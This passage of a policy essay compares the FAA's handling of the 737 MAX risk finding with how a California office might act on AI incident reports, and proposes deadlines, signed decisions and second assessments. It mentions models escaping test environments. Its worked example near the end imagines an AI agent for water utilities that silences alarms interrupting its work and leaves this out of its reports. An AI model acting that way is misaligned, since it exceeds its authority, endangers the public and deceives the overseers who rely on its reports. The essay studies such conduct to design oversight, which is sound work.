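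The data are harder for an AI agency to obtain than they were for the FAA. An airliner crash is impossible to hide, flight recorders preserve what happened, and the FAA knew roughly how many hours the fleet had flown. The records of an AI incident are usually on the developer's computers. OpenAI's John Lindsay told legislators that outside specialists were helping the company review billions of its models' actions. Cal OES would have a short statement from the developer, and SB 53's reporting section gives it no power to demand the logs.

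The FAA also had an established method, TARAM, whatever its faults. An AI agency would have little data for applying it to models that escape during tests. The formula requires the frequency of the fault and the chance that one occurrence leads to a disaster. Anthropic's search gives a rough frequency of three break-ins in 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000. But an outside contractor had left those tests connected to the internet by mistake, so the figure partly measures the contractor's error, and Anthropic has since changed how it runs them.

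There is almost no evidence for the second number, the chance that a break-in ends in catastrophe. OpenAI's one break-in and Anthropic's three caused no catastrophe. That result would be likely if one such event in 1,000 ended in catastrophe, but even if half did, there would be a 1-in-16 chance of seeing none in four. The FAA's engineers also had little evidence about how pilots would respond to MCAS, with only two known activations, but they could have tested ordinary crews in a simulator. An AI agency would need a safe way to test what a model does after it escapes, and the next model may behave differently.

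The FAA itself wrote the alarming document in the 737 MAX case. After the first crash, its engineers had to quantify the risk, state their assumption about pilots and make a recommendation to a board. Those papers did not prevent the second crash, but they later let Congress, journalists and the National Academies see where the reasoning was weak. Cal OES does not have to write anything comparable about an individual incident report. If an official there misjudged one, a later inquiry might find the company's paragraph on file but no record of what anyone had concluded from it.

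## Safeguards that keep a finding moving, and their costs

The FAA's December 2018 analysis reached a board in Seattle that could act on it. The board considered it and made a decision, but nobody then had to test the analysis's main assumption, take it to the agency's leaders or send it to airlines and Congress. Congress and the FAA have since made some of these steps compulsory. Their rules are a useful starting point for offices that receive AI incident reports, although several of them would not have changed what happened to the MAX.

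### What Congress and the FAA changed

The U.S. Congress (2020) passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act 21 months after the second crash. Most of it concerns the approval of new designs. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, lists closer supervision of the manufacturers' employees who do certification work and new attention to how pilots interact with automated systems.

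A clause in section 130 requires the FAA to notify the responsible committees of Congress of the findings of a TARAM analysis, like the one on the MAX, if the analysis follows a fatal airliner accident and the agency expects to need an airworthiness directive to correct the design. The Lion Air crash would have met both conditions. But the clause sets no deadline, so the FAA might have complied even if it had sent the estimate of 15 crashes after the second crash. The clause also does not require the agency to publish anything.

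The FAA put this duty into *Monitor Safety/Analyze Data* (2023), its internal instructions for handling faults in service. Engineers must send the findings to their division, which must forward them to the office that notifies Congress. These instructions do not give a number of days either.

The *Safe Operations of Shared Airspace Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Maria Cantwell and six colleagues, would require a TARAM analysis after every fatal airliner accident in the United States, even if nobody suspects the design, and a report to Congress within 30 days of the analysis. The rule would not have covered either MAX crash, because both happened abroad. Had it applied to the Lion Air crash, Congress would have received the MAX analysis by 2 January 2019, 67 days before the Ethiopian crash.

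The FAA must therefore tell Congress about some TARAM results and, as the table shows, share some within the agency. It has no general duty to publish them.

| Where the MAX finding stopped | Safeguard | What aviation has now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board accepted an untested assumption | A risk threshold that forces a written decision | Board review above two-thirds of the risk guideline | A signed memo is necessary only if the board takes no action |
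| Senior managers may not have seen the figures | A named senior official who must sign | A branch manager must warn the division director if a delay or new data pushes the interim risk over the guideline | The warning may stop there |
| The software was months away | A deadline for the interim period | Engineers calculate when the risk will reach the guideline | The date depends on the same assumptions |
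| Nobody independent checked the estimate | A second assessment | Someone other than the author must review it | The reviewer may work in the same office |
| Airlines and regulators did not receive the figures | Automatic notice | A general duty to share safety information abroad | No list of what to share |
| Congress heard that the crash was a "one-off" | Access for legislators | Notice after some fatal accidents | No deadline |
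| Staff with doubts depended on their managers | Protected channels | A confidential reporting program and an ombudsman | Someone has to notice the error first |

### Making someone decide

Under the current order, the manager of the certification branch must sign a memo accepting any risk above the guideline that the board decides not to act on. This rule would not have applied to the MAX, because the board planned to act.

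A better trigger would be any decision to leave a product in use with a fault that could kill people. The memo could be a single page giving the expected harm before the fix, the most important assumption, the evidence for it and the date of the next decision. For the MAX, the agency would have had very little evidence to list, which would have given an official who had to sign the page a good reason to ask for a simulator trial.

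Someone senior enough to order the trial should sign. An FAA order already requires staff to brief managers immediately about urgent hazards, so that the information can reach executives. But engineers may finish the full risk analysis after starting an emergency directive, and the order does not explicitly require a second briefing when they do. The MAX estimate came almost four weeks after the directive, so a rule that required only the first briefing would not have covered it.

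An official who must sign for a finding may ground safe aircraft for fear of blame, and one who receives hundreds of memos will stop reading them. Engineers who know that a risk estimate above a certain number creates extra work may be tempted to keep their estimates just below it. An agency can reduce this temptation by basing the trigger on the high end of the estimated range and keeping a record of every input. It can limit the number of memos by sending senior officials only the cases where that high estimate exceeds the guideline.

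A deadline calculated from the estimate would have fallen in late April 2019, after the second MAX crash. An agency can avoid relying on its estimate by having permission to keep using the product lapse after a fixed interval, such as a month, unless an official renews it. With a one-month interval, the FAA would have had to renew its decision in January and again in February.

However, if a late signature automatically grounded hundreds of aircraft, a clerical error could strand thousands of passengers. Automatically passing an overdue case to the next official up would be safer. The MAX board met again on 6 February and the fleet kept flying, so a renewal would have helped only if someone had been required to present new evidence.

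### Getting the finding to other people

The FAA now requires someone who did not perform a risk analysis to review its assumptions before the board sees it. Engineers must also share their data on pilot responses with the office that certifies designs, so that the office can correct its assumptions. The board must include representatives of flight testing and of the division that deals with pilot training. These are sensible responses to the MAX case, in which training officials may never have seen the figure of one crew in 100. But a reviewer from the same office may share the analyst's habits and be reluctant to embarrass a colleague.

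The National Academies suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, as a model. A plant's operator can present new information before the commission makes a final enforcement decision. The commission's staff assess its oversight process each year, and outside bodies have also evaluated it. The commission publishes both sets of results online.

For a single urgent case, the second assessor should choose a value for the most uncertain input before seeing the first team's value. Otherwise the first number is likely to influence the second. The assessor also needs access to the manufacturer's data, such as the results of Boeing's simulator test.

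A second assessment takes time and uses scarce experts. In early December 2018, about 300 MAXs were flying, and the FAA's assumptions implied 0.12 expected deaths per week, or 1.2 if one crew in ten failed to handle the malfunction. Warnings and training should therefore begin while the second assessment is under way.

Outsiders can also publicly review an agency's actions afterward. The National Transportation Safety Board rated 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable after the January 2025 midair collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. The board cannot force the FAA to change its position, but anyone can see where the two disagree. SB 53 creates no comparable body to grade how California handles AI reports.

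Operators and foreign regulators need less detail than an assessor, but they need it sooner. The 2020 Act directs the FAA to encourage the sharing of "continued operational safety information" with other countries, but does not specify any document. An automatic notice could cover, in three sentences, what may go wrong, how often the agency expects it, and what the agency is relying on operators to do. The drawback is that people who receive too many notices stop reading them and miss the important ones.

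Legislators given access to a report can demand answers from senior officials, but they may leak it or use it against political opponents. A confidential briefing with a fixed publication date would limit both problems, since a leak would gain little. It would also prevent the agency from keeping the matter private indefinitely.

Staff need their own way to report a finding in case managers block the other routes. Section 113 of the Act requires a confidential reporting program for FAA engineers and inspectors, and the agency must review their reports thoroughly. The Act also extends whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *Division V*, a summary by the Office of Senator Cantwell. A Boeing employee who revealed the slow simulator test could now claim that protection if the result pointed to a breach of safety rules.

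Congress had reason to think FAA staff needed help. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) described cases in which managers overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. It also cited a draft survey in which many employees said their leaders cared more about helping industry. But there is no evidence that an engineer tried to raise the December analysis with senior managers and failed. A protected channel might have made more difference in March 2019, when engineers recommended grounding the aircraft and managers waited for better data.

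The FAA's order includes a less demanding version of the same idea. An engineer can bring a possible hazard to the board without a manager's approval if one senior colleague supports it.

### Proposals for agencies that receive AI reports

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover how governments should act on information about AI risks, though in less detail than the aviation rules. In June 2025, the state-commissioned report that shaped SB 53 suggested that existing regulators could handle many of the dangers that incident reports uncover, and that the state should look for gaps in their powers. Relying on these regulators would help an office like Cal OES, which cannot itself restrict a model. But it would also add a point where a report could stall, because the second agency might assume the first was handling it.

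The Carnegie Endowment report listed sorting reports by urgency as an option for California. This would determine which report an official reads first, but the state would still have to specify who decides what to do about it, and by when.

Democratic lawmakers in Congress have asked for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to review how the FAA assessed the risks of a new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). The MAX analysis lacked this kind of second assessment, but the request covers only one tool and would not make such reviews routine.

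California could adopt the main aviation safeguards with small changes to SB 53. The law could require Cal OES to record a conclusion on each report within a set number of days, instead of only "reviewing" it. Where the law now says the office "may" forward a report, it could require the office to forward serious ones or record why it did not. The yearly summary could also state how many reports the office received, decided, forwarded and left overdue. Publishing these numbers would let legislators see whether reports were stalling, without revealing any company's secrets.

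### The case for confidentiality

Companies and employees may report less if they expect publicity, especially when reporting is voluntary. The U.S. Code partly addresses this by limiting the disclosure of certain safety reports. The limit does not apply once someone has removed the information likely to identify the person or organization that submitted the report, so the FAA can protect a source and still tell airlines about the danger.

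Anonymous reporting works less well for AI. An anonymous report about a faulty sensor could have come from any of hundreds of airlines, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify the developer. Making reporting compulsory does not fully solve the problem either, because the state still depends on the developer to be candid about what happened and whether it qualifies as an incident.

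Officials also need their staff to be candid. Engineers who expect to see their worst estimate in a newspaper may choose a milder one or put less in writing. An agency can publish its final conclusion and main assumptions while keeping drafts and internal arguments private. That protects much of the discussion, but engineers may still worry if a colleague is named beside the final number. The agency should therefore publish it under the name of the official who made the decision.

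Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a finding. Customers need to know what a product may do and how to protect themselves, but they rarely need to know the design or training method behind it. News of a fault may embarrass a company and reduce its sales, but that doesn't make the fault a trade secret.

Security is a much stronger reason for secrecy. A report that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards could help an attacker until the developer fixes the problem. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw first and publish after about 90 days. An AI agency could do the same, and could warn users immediately without describing the method. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer may never be able to fix every copy, so some details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

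Secrecy can stall a finding. The FAA restricts cybersecurity cases to staff who need to know, and a specialist can decide to handle one outside the normal process. A similar exception at an AI agency might cover most of its serious reports. Secret cases should still have a named decision-maker, a deadline and a second assessor with the right clearance.

False alarms will be common however carefully an agency works. Suppose it receives 100 reports a year, of which five describe a danger that will seriously hurt people. If its first screening catches four of those five and wrongly flags a fifth of the other 95, it will flag 23 reports, and 19 will be false alarms. That is acceptable if an expert then spends two days on each flagged report, but not if the agency orders all 23 companies to withdraw their products. The agency should therefore require little evidence for an easy step, such as asking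 for logs, and much more for a disruptive one, such as ordering a withdrawal.

The public may also misread a crude estimate, as some newspapers did in 2019 when they reported a likely cockpit emergency as a likely crash. The FAA could have made this less likely by publishing a range, the risk per flight and the assumption about pilots alongside the total, though some headlines would still have used only the largest number. An agency can brief operators and specialists a few days before it publishes so they can explain the figure, but it cannot prevent all alarm, and some alarm is justified.

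### One AI report, day by day

Suppose a company's AI agent maintains software for water utilities and does 100,000 jobs a day. In a sample of 200,000 jobs, the company finds four in which the agent switched off an alarm that was interrupting its work and left this out of its report. That implies two cases a day. The company believes that utility staff notice 99 in 100 cases, and that one in 20 of the cases they miss will lead to a serious failure of the water supply. It expects to release a corrected version of the agent in 60 days.

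On these figures, there will be 120 cases before the fix, and staff will miss 1.2 of them. The expected number of serious failures is 0.06, so the chance of at least one is about 6 percent. Suppose the state office that receives the report has a guideline of 0.1 and all seven safeguards.

| Day | Who must act | What they decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Duty officer | Decides whether anyone could be hurt within days, and assigns a named analyst |
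| 2 | Analyst | Asks for the logs and the evidence behind each figure; the company has none for "99 in 100" |
| 4 | Analyst | Estimates 0.06 failures, or 0.6 if staff notice only 90 in 100; the higher figure forces a written decision |
| 5 | Director | Signs a decision to leave the agent in use for now, warn utilities and order a second assessment |
| 6 | Notices officer | Tells utilities and their regulators what to look for and how much depends on their staff |
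| 14 | Outside assessors | Report a trial with 100 planted cases, in which staff missed 12 |
| 15 | Director | Asks the utilities' regulator to bar the agent from alarm systems |
| 30 | Director | Briefs legislators in confidence and renews or changes the decision |
| 60 | Director | Confirms that the fix works, or the case passes to the governor's office |
| 90 | Director | Publishes the conclusion, the assumptions and what the office got wrong |

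An agency employee who disagreed with the decision on day 5 could take the case to the outside assessors through a protected channel, without waiting for the director.

If staff miss 12 cases in 100, the expected number of serious failures over the 45 days remaining on day 15 is 0.54, more than five times the guideline. The trial is small, but even if the true miss rate were half as high, the expected number would be 0.27, still more than twice the guideline. The director therefore has good grounds for asking the regulator to step in.

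The schedule is optimistic, especially in allowing only nine days to organize the trial. Even on this schedule, the chance of a serious failure during the first 15 days is about 1 in 6, unless the warning makes staff more careful. If the trial took until day 45, the chance would rise to about 42 percent. The director could avoid this risk by asking for a restriction on day 5, but if staff do notice 99 cases in 100, the utilities would lose a useful tool for little benefit.

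### What the safeguards would still miss

The outside assessors tested one assumption but accepted another, that one missed case in 20 leads to a serious failure. That figure may be too low. Alarms go off most often when something is wrong, so the agent may be most likely to silence them then. If the true figure is one in two, the expected number of failures is ten times higher at every stage. Two teams can easily make the same error, particularly if both take the figure from the company. A second assessment is more useful if the assessors first list every input and rank them by how much an error in each would change the result.

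The count of four cases could also be too low. The agent left its actions out of its reports, and the company found only the cases that appeared in its logs. If its search caught a quarter of the cases, the true rate is eight a day. The FAA did not have this difficulty with MCAS, which could not hide its actions from a flight recorder.

The company might also have run its own trial, seen staff miss many cases and kept the result to itself, as Boeing apparently did with its test pilot's slow response. Section 105 of the 2020 Act requires aircraft manufacturers to give the FAA certain safety-critical information and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for not doing so. A penalty helps only if someone discovers the omission, so the analyst should ask the company in writing whether it has ever tested the assumption. A false answer would be much harder to excuse as an oversight than silence.

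These steps begin only if the company sends a report. Even then, officials can meet every deadline, sign every page and make a bad decision. The MAX board might have followed many of these rules and still believed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.
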